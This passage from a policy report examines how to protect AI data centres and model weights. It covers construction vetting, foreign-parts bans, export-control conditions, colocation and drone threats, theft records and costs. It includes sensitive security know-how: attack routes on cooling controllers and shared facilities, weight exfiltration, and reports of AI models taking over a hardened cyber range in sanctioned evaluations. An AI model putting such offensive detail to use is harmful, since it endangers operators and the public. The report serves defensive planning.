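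The Energy Department can be stricter than the SCIF specifications in more restricted areas. Berkeley Lab, one of the department's laboratories, notes that an earlier version of the order counted permanent residents as foreign nationals, and the 2026 order still includes rules for approving some of them. A permanent resident may therefore be eligible to build a SCIF but need individual approval to enter part of a department site.

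The order's deadlines are also long for a building site. If officials learn something worrying about a foreign national who already has access, they have 30 days to decide whether to suspend it. If they suspend it, they have another 45 days to make a final decision. Workers can close many walls in a month, so a lease should allow the site security manager to exclude someone at once while officials investigate.

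Some existing rules could also be used for security. Because of old contamination, the tenant on one of the two Oak Ridge areas needs the department's approval to dig. The department could grant that approval only if an observer is present while crews lay cables and fill in the trench.

A military base offers a data centre more protection if the centre is inside the base fence. Under the SCIF specifications, a base with its own response force counts as an extra layer of security, which can justify simpler construction and a slower alarm response. The site loses that benefit if the Air Force moves the fence so that the site is outside it. If the site stays inside, workers go through the base's entry checks, usually an identity check and a search of criminal records. These checks may catch a wanted criminal but are unlikely to catch a foreign agent with no criminal record.

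### Opening an AI campus one hall at a time

At the hypothetical four-hall site, chips are due in hall 1 on 1 October 2027 and protected weights on 1 January 2028, while crews are still building the other three halls. The owner could put one fence around the whole campus and a second around each hall as it nears completion. Builders and operating staff would have separate gates, car parks and routes, so that deliveries for hall 4 would not have to pass hall 1.

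Each hall would change status as work progressed:

| Status | Who can enter | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Under construction | Builders on the site list | Builders leave and specialists search the empty hall |
| Being equipped | Named installers, with escorts for anyone not vetted | Inspectors check the equipment, connections and accounts |
| Holding weights | Vetted staff, and others only with an escort | The hall returns to an earlier status if builders need to open its structure |

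The last rule matters because finished halls still need building work. If a pipe behind a wall in hall 1 leaks, the operator could screen off that area, escort the repair crew and search the area afterwards. For a larger job, the operator might have to move the weights out first.

Separating the halls greatly reduces the need for escorts. Suppose the campus has 2,000 builders and one escort can watch five people. Escorting all of them would take 400 escorts per shift. If fences keep most builders away from hall 1, and only 20 have to enter its cooling plant to connect hall 2, four escorts are enough. The SCIF specifications leave the actual ratio to the site security manager. Even four escorts could be hard to find under the SL5 draft's rule for Red Zones, which requires them to come from the most heavily vetted staff.

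Shared utilities are harder to separate. The SL5 draft calls for physical protection, such as hardened conduit and alarms, on cables that carry a weight enclave's traffic between buildings. That would make it harder for a crew digging nearby to tap a cable unnoticed. Temporary power and network connections also need attention, because builders could set one up for convenience and leave it in place when they go.

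The first full inspection should take place before the chips arrive. An empty hall is easier to search than one full of racks, and it has less electrical noise to hide a transmitter. Inspectors could compare the walls and ducts with photographs that the surveillance technicians took before crews covered them. They would then change the locks and record everything that entered the hall. If the search takes two weeks and the owner allows another two for repairs, the builders have to leave hall 1 by about 1 September 2027.

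By December the first inspection is partly out of date, because installers have spent two months fitting chips, cables and cooling equipment. Before any weights arrive, inspectors should search the places where those installers worked, check the software on the equipment and look for unexpected network connections. Testers can then try to steal the worthless file described earlier.

At handover, the operator cancels the builders' badges, keys and passwords. Remote access is easier to miss, since a supplier may have installed its own connection in a chiller or generator. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, recommends turning off remote access by default, reviewing suppliers' connections and keeping the networks for power, cooling and tenants separate. The firm notes that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets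 and raised the temperature. A similar attack on the cooling in an AI hall could stop a training run.

A supplier may insist on monitoring its equipment as a condition of the warranty. A one-way link would let the supplier read temperatures and fault reports from the equipment but not send it commands. To change a setting, the supplier would have to ask the operator or send a technician under escort.

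### Scarce workers and foreign specialists

Strict vetting limits the number of people who can do the work. The rebuilding of the US embassy in Moscow relied on workers with Top Secret clearances, but that was a single office building, and few construction markets could supply thousands of electricians and pipefitters with the same clearance. A more practical rule would require clearances only for workers who close and finish the walls of halls that will hold model weights, which is roughly how the SCIF specifications divide the work in low-threat countries.

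This arrangement has a weakness, because other workers still build the foundations and frame, where the Moscow bugs were. Surveillance technicians would need to watch the concrete and utility work, and the owner would need to know where any prefabricated parts came from. Technicians are scarce too, but training a few dozen is probably easier than clearing an entire workforce.

Only the manufacturer's own engineers may know how to start up a new chiller, turbine or rack of chips, and some of them will live abroad. Banning foreign specialists could delay the hall for months or lead to a worse installation. The Energy Department's exemption for escorted vendor staff is a sensible compromise, but an escort without technical training may not recognise sabotage, such as a malicious software update to a cooling controller.

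The operator could pair each visiting specialist with one of its own engineers. It could also ask the manufacturer to send software in advance for testing, then have the visitor install it from a computer owned by the site.

### Employment law

US law restricts screening construction workers by citizenship. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers generally may not reject citizens, many permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status. The statute makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires such discrimination. The SCIF specifications say only that builders "should" use citizens, and they expressly allow others. A private developer that rejected a refugee because of this recommendation might be breaking the law.

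A lease could strengthen the developer's position by stating which areas require citizens and why, although lawyers would have to confirm that the lease counts as a government contract. In Britain, the Equality Act permits proportionate measures to safeguard national security. EU law restricts discrimination against workers from other member states but allows exceptions for public security. A state-backed site in any of these places would be legally safer with rules limited to particular rooms than with a campus-wide ban.

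Narrow citizenship rules may also give better security. Citizenship is a weak indicator of whether a particular worker is a spy. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, was American. Individual checks, escorts and searches apply to disloyal citizens as well as to foreign agents.

### When a hall opens too early

The overseas SCIF rules allow a room to open with interim accreditation if it has passed inspection but some documents are missing, or if its documents are complete but the final inspection is still to come. The first exception seems reasonable for an AI hall, but the second is much riskier because a thief could copy the weights before the inspectors arrived.

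Officials facing a deadline may accept unfinished protection even when the danger is obvious. In July 1984 most of the US embassy staff in Beirut moved to a new building before contractors had finished securing it. The steel gates for its entrances were on site but not yet installed when a suicide bomber drove up to the building on 20 September and killed at least 14 people.

For an AI campus, the pressure to open grows sharply once the chips arrive. If hall 1 has a quarter of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, it can earn $1.2 million a day, so two extra weeks of searching would cost:

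14 days × $1.2 million = $16.8 million

The same two weeks would cost far less before delivery, as long as the owner had allowed for them in the schedule. The inspector should therefore have the power to stop the delivery of the chips as well as the loading of the weights.

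## Foreign parts, foreign investors and sites abroad

Access rules deal with foreign workers individually. A government can also try to keep foreign parts and money out of a site, or to impose security terms on sites in other countries. Excluding all foreign parts and money would be very hard to combine with fast construction. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi were among the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's US building programme. Foreign equipment would be even harder to exclude than foreign money. In Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026), a senior Army official says American industry does not yet make some of the components a data centre needs.

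### The Mills provision

The official was objecting to proposals in Congress, one of which got into the House defence bill for fiscal 2027. Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, persuaded the House Armed Services Committee to add it in June 2026. The website Bill Sponsor lists it as section 2825, which would forbid the Secretary of Defense to sign an enhanced use lease unless the tenant and any operator agree not to install or run data-centre equipment containing a "significant component" from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An enhanced use lease lets a private firm develop spare military land, and the U.S. Army used the same leasing law for its projects at Fort Bliss and Dugway.

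Section 2825 counts three things as significant components:

- certain printed circuit boards, which an existing defence purchasing law defines
- advanced chips, including any made with 14-nanometre technology or smaller (a smaller number means a newer generation)
- any other part with a unique function that the Secretary considers a national security risk

The chip clause might change little, because most leading AI chips come from Taiwan. The circuit boards matter more, because China makes about half of the world's supply and servers, network switches and power equipment all contain them. The ban depends on the manufacturer's home country as well as the factory's location, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by making the boards in Thailand. That could rule out many of the optical modules that link AI chips, since Chinese firms are among the largest suppliers.

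Some parts useful to a spy might still be allowed. Many controllers for cooling and power use older chips, which fall outside the 14-nanometre limit. The Secretary could add them, but section 2825 does not define "data facility equipment", so a tenant might argue that it does not cover a chiller. The section also does not require anyone to inspect the parts, so a board from an approved country could still arrive with malicious firmware.

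The section has no phase-in period and no exception for a part that only a covered country makes. It bans operating the equipment as well as installing it, so it would apply to spare parts and replacement servers throughout a lease that might last 50 years. But it applies only when the Secretary enters into a lease, so a developer that signed before the bill became law would probably not be bound by it.

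### The Army's warning and the bill's status

The Army called the ban an "unworkable standard" that would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). That figure is hard to assess without a list of the projects behind it. At the construction cost of $20 million a megawatt that FMJ reported, it would pay for:

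$1.3 billion ÷ $20 million = 65 megawatts

The figure is small for an AI campus, so it is unlikely to be the full cost of the Army's plans. The Army also has a stake in the outcome because it wants the tenants.

In *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (Quesada, 2026), the head of the US circuit-board makers' association, who supports the ban, says the association's members "stand ready" to build secure supply chains. This is compatible with the Army's complaint, because the supply chains they are ready to build may not exist yet. A developer ordering servers next spring needs boards that a factory already makes.

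The White House took a milder position than the Army. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy H.R. 8800* (2026) "strongly opposes" several other sections of the bill, but on section 2825 it only asks to work with Congress so that "immediate and broad restrictions" do not deter investors. This wording is compatible with a narrower ban or a later start. Congress could, for example, let the Secretary publish a list of parts with no other source, allow each part for two years and require tests on it during that time.

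Representative John Garamendi's amendment instead called for a certification before any lease, including an assessment of supply-chain risks from foreign hardware and software (House Armed Services Committee, 2026). It also covered personnel security during construction, which Mills's provision does not. An assessment would let officials accept a harmless Chinese board and reject a suspicious one from elsewhere, but it would require far more work for each lease. The committee rejected Democratic data-centre amendments, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026). Mother Jones reports that the Mills ban was the only regulatory provision on data centres in the committee's bill.

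The House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A vote to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. Staff from both chambers have been merging the two versions since September. The law firm Holland & Knight expects many partisan House provisions to change or disappear, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Negotiations were still under way on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). The Mills provision is therefore not law. If Congress does not finish the bill before new members take office in January, the new Congress will have to start again.

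### China's rule for half-built sites

China went further in 2025 by applying a ban to projects already under way. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report, says new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered sites less than 30 per cent complete to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

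The 30 per cent threshold comes from two unnamed sources, who did not identify the regulators and were unsure whether the guidance applied nationwide. One of them said a privately developed, state-funded project in a north-western province had stopped before construction began.

| | Mills provision | China's reported guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Leased US military land | New data centres with any state funding |
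| Banned parts | Certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other parts the Secretary names, from four countries | All foreign AI chips |
| Projects under way | Probably exempt if the lease is already signed | Below 30 per cent, remove or cancel; above it, case by case |
| Exceptions | None in the text | At officials' discretion for advanced projects |

A completion threshold makes sense because changing equipment usually costs more as a building nears its opening. But it needs a definition. On the hypothetical four-hall site, suppose that shared roads and utilities take 20 per cent of the budget and each hall takes another 20 per cent. When hall 1 is finished, the site is 25 per cent complete if officials count halls. If they count money, it is:

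20 per cent + 20 per cent = 40 per cent

The same site would have to remove its chips under one definition and could ask to keep them under the other. A lease could avoid the dispute by using a dated event, such as the delivery of chips to each hall.

China could be strict partly because Huawei and other domestic firms make AI chips. But those chips were harder to use with existing software, and US sanctions limited how many China could make. Reuters noted that the ban might widen the American lead in computing power. Officials have since left room for foreign technology. A draft plan for a $295 billion national network calls for 80 per cent domestic technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

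In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), while one large data centre can use more than 400,000 newer chips. The rule for state-funded sites may still apply, since the permission was for private companies. But although the government was willing to halt projects, it found a complete ban hard to sustain when computing power was scarce.

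### Reviewing investors and equipment

An investor may gain influence over a site without supplying any parts. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies, can review foreign takeovers, some smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, and purchases or leases of land near military sites. Most filings are voluntary. A contested case can take 105 days without extensions: 45 for review, 45 for investigation and 15 for the president's decision.

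A developer should therefore settle its ownership well before it needs construction money. CFIUS can approve an investment on conditions, such as keeping the investor out of data halls and away from technical information. But it generally has no power over a foreign company that starts a new business, unless the land is sensitive. The investor terms in the Biden order would have closed that gap on federal land, and the ownership rules at Oak Ridge still do.

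CFIUS can also act after a purchase. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency company, to sell land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and remove its equipment. MineOne had owned the land for almost two years, a long time for a neighbour that might be collecting signals. Britain has a similar power under its National Security and Investment Act. Buyers must notify the government before certain deals in AI and data infrastructure, and ministers can examine some deals they were not told about up to five years later.

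In July 2026 the White House strongly supported adding a CFIUS reform to the defence bill. The Office of Management and Budget wants the committee to have more authority over harmful investments and a quicker process for beneficial ones. For a national AI site, the most useful change would be clear authority to review new construction.

Equipment falls under a separate Commerce Department power over information and communications technology. The department can block a purchase from a company tied to a foreign adversary, attach conditions to it or ban a whole class of products. It can also restrict products already in use. In June 2024 it banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from making new US sales, and later that year from sending updates to existing customers. Customers could keep the software, but without updates it soon protected them poorly.

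If officials did the same to a maker of cooling controllers, an AI site might have to replace working equipment in every hall. Issuing the ban before developers placed their orders would be much cheaper. Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that the Commerce Department had drafted limits on selling Chinese equipment for US data centres, but the administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. Unlike the Mills provision, those limits could have applied to sites on private land.

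### The AI Diffusion Rule and what followed

A government has less power over a site abroad, but it may control something the site needs, such as advanced chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, let buyers in about 18 allied countries import advanced American chips fairly freely and kept strict controls on countries such as China. It limited how many chips most other countries could import, but an operator there could get more by being approved as a "validated end user".

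As a condition of approval, operators had to protect buildings, networks, staff and supply chains, with the strictest FedRAMP standards as a benchmark for cybersecurity. Shah and Feldman note that the rule also restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. These controls applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

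The rule also spread the risk by requiring a company with worldwide approval to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with one million chips could place at most 70,000 in the UAE. It would then lose only a small share of its computing in a hostile takeover there, but the limits gave less protection against theft of model weights, because a thief would need only one copy.

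In May 2025, two days before most of these duties were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead, along with a 2024 proposal to make US cloud companies verify the identity of customers training AI models. Older rules still required licences for advanced chips going to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials could attach security conditions to each licence, but operators no longer had one published list to design for.

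A stricter rule was issued on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It bars data centres outside the United States from providing significant computing power to Chinese clients without a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The rule is meant to limit what Chinese companies can compute, and it does not replace the Diffusion Rule's conditions on how a site protects model weights.

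### The Gulf agreements

The largest tests of the newer approach are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, prevent the diversion of US technology, and invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a broader AI partnership with the United States and promised to protect US technology from foreign influence.

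The same month, the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, or the equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the announcement did not specify. The public terms cover keeping chips out of China in far more detail than protecting weights, and include no Security Level. An AI company would have to ask what the licence required before sending a model there.

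The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, and Humain planned to open its first halls in Riyadh and Dammam the same year. Drone strikes in the Gulf have since shown that chip licences address only part of the danger.

The chip approvals do leave the United States some continuing influence. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the 35,000 chips for G42 would use:

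35,000 × 2 kilowatts = 70,000 kilowatts, or 70 megawatts

Filling even the first 200 megawatts would take more chips and therefore more approvals. Officials could inspect the first batch before licensing the next.

### Sharing a building with other tenants

Many companies abroad rent space in a building they do not control, an arrangement called colocation. Tenants install their own servers and share power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman say colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Landlords seldom reveal who else is in the building, and a shortage of space leaves tenants with little choice.

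An American company could end up training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant. Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman worry most about physical access. Short-term local contractors constantly swap servers, so someone with a valid badge might hide a device nearby or replace a part with an altered one. Flaws in shared management and cooling systems can also let one tenant reach another's equipment.

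A neighbour is also well placed to pick up leaking radio signals. In open space, signal power falls with the square of distance, so a receiver half a metre from a rack gets about 10,000 times as much power as one 50 metres away. Metal walls and other machines complicate the calculation, but sharing a room removes the protection that distance gives an isolated building.

Shah and Feldman cite no known theft of weights from a neighbouring rack. The risk is probably lower for the largest training runs, which tend to fill whole halls or buildings. It matters more for inference, because a company may place smaller clusters, each holding a copy of the model, in many cities to answer users quickly. November's rule may remove some Chinese tenants that rent AI computing, but it might not affect one that kept ordinary office servers in the next room.

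A company can reduce the danger through its lease. It can rent an entire hall, bring its own technicians and require notice before the landlord admits a new tenant or changes a maintenance contractor. It should also ask for the right to leave without penalty if it objects to the newcomer. A landlord might refuse these terms in a tight market, which would give the company a good reason to run only its less sensitive models there.

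### What an exporting country can enforce

Some duties are fairly easy to check from a distance, and others depend almost entirely on the host country.

| Duty | How the exporting country could check | What it could do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips at the approved site | Serial-number counts and signed location checks | Refuse more chips and spare parts |
| Exclude certain customers | Usage records and audits | Withdraw the licence |
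| Run only approved firmware | The chip proves its identity and software remotely | The AI company withholds the key to the weights |
| Guard the halls and vet staff | Visits, if the host permits them | Hold up the next phase |
| Keep the host's own spies out | Very little | Keep the most sensitive weights at home |

A location check can use the time a reply takes. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than:

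10 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 300 kilometres per millisecond = 1,500 kilometres away

A server in Abu Dhabi could therefore show that a chip had not gone to Beijing, provided that nobody had extracted the chip's key. The check does not show who is using the chip. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed change to the House defence bill, would require the Commerce Department to assess security mechanisms for reliably verifying what has happened to exported chips.

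An AI company can enforce the firmware duty itself by sending the weights encrypted and keeping the key at home until the chips pass a check that they are genuine and running approved software. If the site later failed an inspection, the company could refuse to issue a key after the next restart. But a chip that is already running has the weights in its memory, and people with physical access may be able to attack the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chip makers do not promise protection against such attacks.

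Suppliers can exert pressure too. Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026). Its sales teams reportedly gave the instruction without written notice. According to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026), the limit applies to future agreements, and Nvidia has also cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half. An unwritten rule is hard for outsiders to audit, and a data centre could obey this one while selling 49 per cent of its services to Chinese companies.

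The threat of losing chips can work quickly. After the November rule, at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. But the threat works best against breaches that someone can detect, such as renting chips to a banned customer, which leaves contracts, payments and usage records. If a host country's intelligence service copies a model, it may leave no such records, and it can order local staff to keep quiet.

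## Whether the present threat justifies the cost and delay

Because spies can copy a model without leaving records, it is hard to judge how much protection is worth buying. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported no confirmed public case of model-weight theft as of December 2025. The closest case since then has been a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers.

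### The public record of theft

Before 2026, the known losses of model weights were leaks by people who had permission to hold a copy. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. A more secure building would not have prevented either leak, though handing out fewer copies might have.

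In early October 2026, intruders used Fireworks' internal credentials to enter customer accounts. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in some accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group. On 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider hosting those machines. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the data exposed.

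This may be the first confirmed weight theft, depending on whether the intruders copied the files or only gained access to them. But Fireworks mainly serves open models, so the files were probably customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The case supports applying SL3 duties to every firm that hosts an AI company's machines, but it is little help in deciding whether to pay for SL5.

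The best-documented insider cases involve research methods. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Security duties at a data centre would not have covered that office. His lawyer notes that the charge is under a recording law and does not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign state (Mint, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*). OpenAI found no sign that he had improperly accessed or transferred weights (PJ Media, *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device*, 2026).

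### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Thefts can take years to become public. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre software between May 2022 and April 2023, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*. Prosecutors announced charges in March 2024, 22 months after the thefts began, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had uploaded the files to a personal Google account, a method a professional spy would probably avoid.

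A company that discovers a theft often has no duty to announce it, and a government that learns of one through its own spies may keep quiet to protect them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that the public would have heard about one in five such thefts by now. After hearing nothing, that person should lower the estimate to:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = about 44 per cent

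If the public would have heard about nine in ten thefts, the lack of reports should lower a 50 per cent estimate that a theft has occurred to about 9 per cent. If most thefts stay secret, the lack of reports should change the estimate little. It should never raise the estimate, so someone who started at 5 per cent should still think theft unlikely.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering a data centre, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. US agencies say six China-based companies did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation weakens the case for expensive protection of a model already on sale, but it does not help a rival copy a model used only for internal research, which is the SL5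 Task Force's main concern.

Stolen weights also lose value as other models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in its hacking tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, so a thief might gain a lead of only a few months. But a spy with lasting access could steal each new model as the company finished it.

### AI systems that can break into networks

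In 2026, the evidence about attackers' abilities changed faster than the record of theft. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much better-defended network with no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

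Each model began with access to the network but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research section. The models devised experiments, built tools and combined information from different machines. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it.

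The test conditions limit what a government can infer about an AI site:

| Condition | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| No person or AI responded to the attack | Whether a security team would have stopped it |
| AISI tested the models with their safeguards off | Whether an attacker could get the same help from the public versions |
| A setup error let the models reach protected internal services directly | Whether they could have broken in from outside |
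| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent updates | Whether a fully protected network would have held |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | How well the result applies to a large AI cluster |

Other evidence suggests that active defence and stronger systems still help. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's own staff and AI agents detected and stopped the activity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes separate tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges but none in the top category.

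The cost of the Zero Energy runs is still a problem for RAND's scale, which grades attackers partly by their budgets. An SL2 attacker has up to $10,000:

$10,000 ÷ $168 = about 60 median runs

An amateur group with an unrestricted model might therefore be able to do work that RAND's experts expected only from a much stronger attacker. The group would still have to obtain such a model and get a foothold in the network. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a British warning that open models could have comparable abilities in 2027. Anyone could download such a model and remove its safeguards. The hypothetical four-hall site receives its first protected weights in January 2028, so its operator should plan for criminals who have these tools.

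This evidence strengthens the case for a hardware limit on outgoing data, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account still has to move about two terabytes of weights out of the building. It also strengthens the case for a separate management network. It gives no new reason to shield the walls, because the models did not use radio leaks or hidden devices.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That is difficult in an SL5 enclave, where staff have to test and sign every program before it runs. They would need a fast route for urgent repairs, with enough checking to stop an attacker from using it to slip in malicious code.

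Attackers are already using AI against governments. In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing public information. The attackers reportedly used an AI-driven tool called ARTEX, and early signs pointed to China, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). They did not reach classified systems, which is modest evidence for isolating the most valuable networks, although investigators can report only the intrusions they find.

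### Drones and the limits of secrecy

The clearest public example of a wartime attack on large commercial data centres was physical. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

Secrecy would have done little to prevent this. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. It is visible in satellite photographs, and its power lines and cooling equipment help identify it. An operator can still usefully hide which hall holds its best model or which substation is most important.

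The choice of site matters more than thick walls. Walls may stop fragments from a nearby explosion, but the operator also has to protect the transformers and chillers outside. When choosing a site, a government can compare how easily hostile forces could reach each candidate and whether one strike could damage several halls or their shared power supply.

Backup capacity has to be far enough from the main site that the same attack is unlikely to hit both, perhaps in another country. Amazon divides its cloud regions into groups of data centres with separate power, so that customers can keep working if one group fails, but the strikes in the UAE disrupted two of the three groups there at once.

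Keeping backups conflicts with advice to keep few copies of the weights. For training, an operator could store encrypted checkpoints at a distant site and keep the key elsewhere. Losing the main site would stop the run, but engineers could resume it once they had enough chips. A service that cannot be interrupted needs a second site ready to run the model.

A tenant can pay for barriers and drone detectors, but air defence is the state's job, and the government decides who may jam radio signals or shoot at aircraft. Cost is also a problem, since a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a long-range attack drone may cost only tens of thousands. An agreement for a national project abroad should specify who will defend the site and whether it has priority over airports, power stations and military bases, because the SL5 draft would not settle these questions.

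### Estimates of the cost

Published estimates cover parts of a secure site, but not a complete SL5 facility.

| Item | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a SCIF | $350 to $1,000 per square foot on average | Area Development |
| Planning, building and accrediting a SCIF | 12 to 24 months or longer | Cushman & Wakefield |
| Putting SL3 controls in place | 6 to 12 months | RAND |
| Activating SL5 at a prepared site | Up to six months | SL5 Task Force |
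| Delaying a new 100-megawatt site by a year | $550 million in lost value | ambitioncapital |

The RAND and Task Force timelines are targets. Some of the work can overlap with construction, so a 12-month security programme does not have to delay the opening by 12 months.

Suppose a 100-megawatt hall takes 18 months to build, and security planning, construction and accreditation run alongside that work. If they take 12 months, they cause no delay. If they take 24, the hall opens six months late. Using ambitioncapital's estimate and spreading the loss evenly over the year:

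6 ÷ 12 × $550 million = $275 million

Starting accreditation earlier could therefore save more than choosing a cheaper wall.

The effect on researchers is less certain. Thiergart expects a strict division of information to reduce productivity but has not quantified the loss. The SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding inside an enclave would greatly affect someone who tests dozens of small changes a day, but would have less effect on a team whose AI agents prepare experiments in advance.

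A rough calculation can compare slower research with the loss of a model. Suppose a rival is six months behind and would catch up by stealing the latest weights. If security makes the developer's research 10 per cent slower, the developer loses six months of progress after:

6 months ÷ 0.10 = 60 months

On these assumptions, preventing one theft every five years would make up for the slower research. If the slowdown were 50 per cent, the developer would lose the same six months in one year. The calculation leaves out sabotage and misuse of a stolen model, which add to the case for security. It also assumes that the rival can use the weights as well as the developer can, so it may overstate the damage from theft.

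### Secrecy and the public

Security can also become an excuse to hide information that has little value to a spy. Residents need to know how much water and electricity a site will use, how loud it will be and when its backup generators will run. A foreign state can estimate much of this from satellite images and public utility records. Withholding the figures would make it harder for residents to object to a badly planned site.

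A government can set disclosure rules separately for each kind of information. Total water use can be public even if the route of a cooling pipe is secret. US chemical law has made a similar distinction since 1986, requiring companies to tell local emergency planners about hazardous materials but letting them withhold some trade secrets from the public. A data centre's fuel and batteries can already fall under these rules. A lease could also list the facts that the tenant must publish before construction, so that local officials do not have to argue for each one.

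Tighter security can also shut out researchers. Once Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, scientists without clearances could no longer use it. A government can preserve access to a public cluster by reserving an open hall or buying replacement computing time, and the budget for a secure hall should include the cost of doing so. The SL5 draft's plan for separate protected and ordinary areas makes it easier to preserve access, provided that the open hall has enough chips for serious work.

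Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. AISI reported both the models' success in Zero Energy and the error in the test's setup, so readers could see that the test had not shown a complete break-in from outside. If a classified programme ran the same test, officials might hear only that the models had succeeded.

### How inspectors could check a secret site

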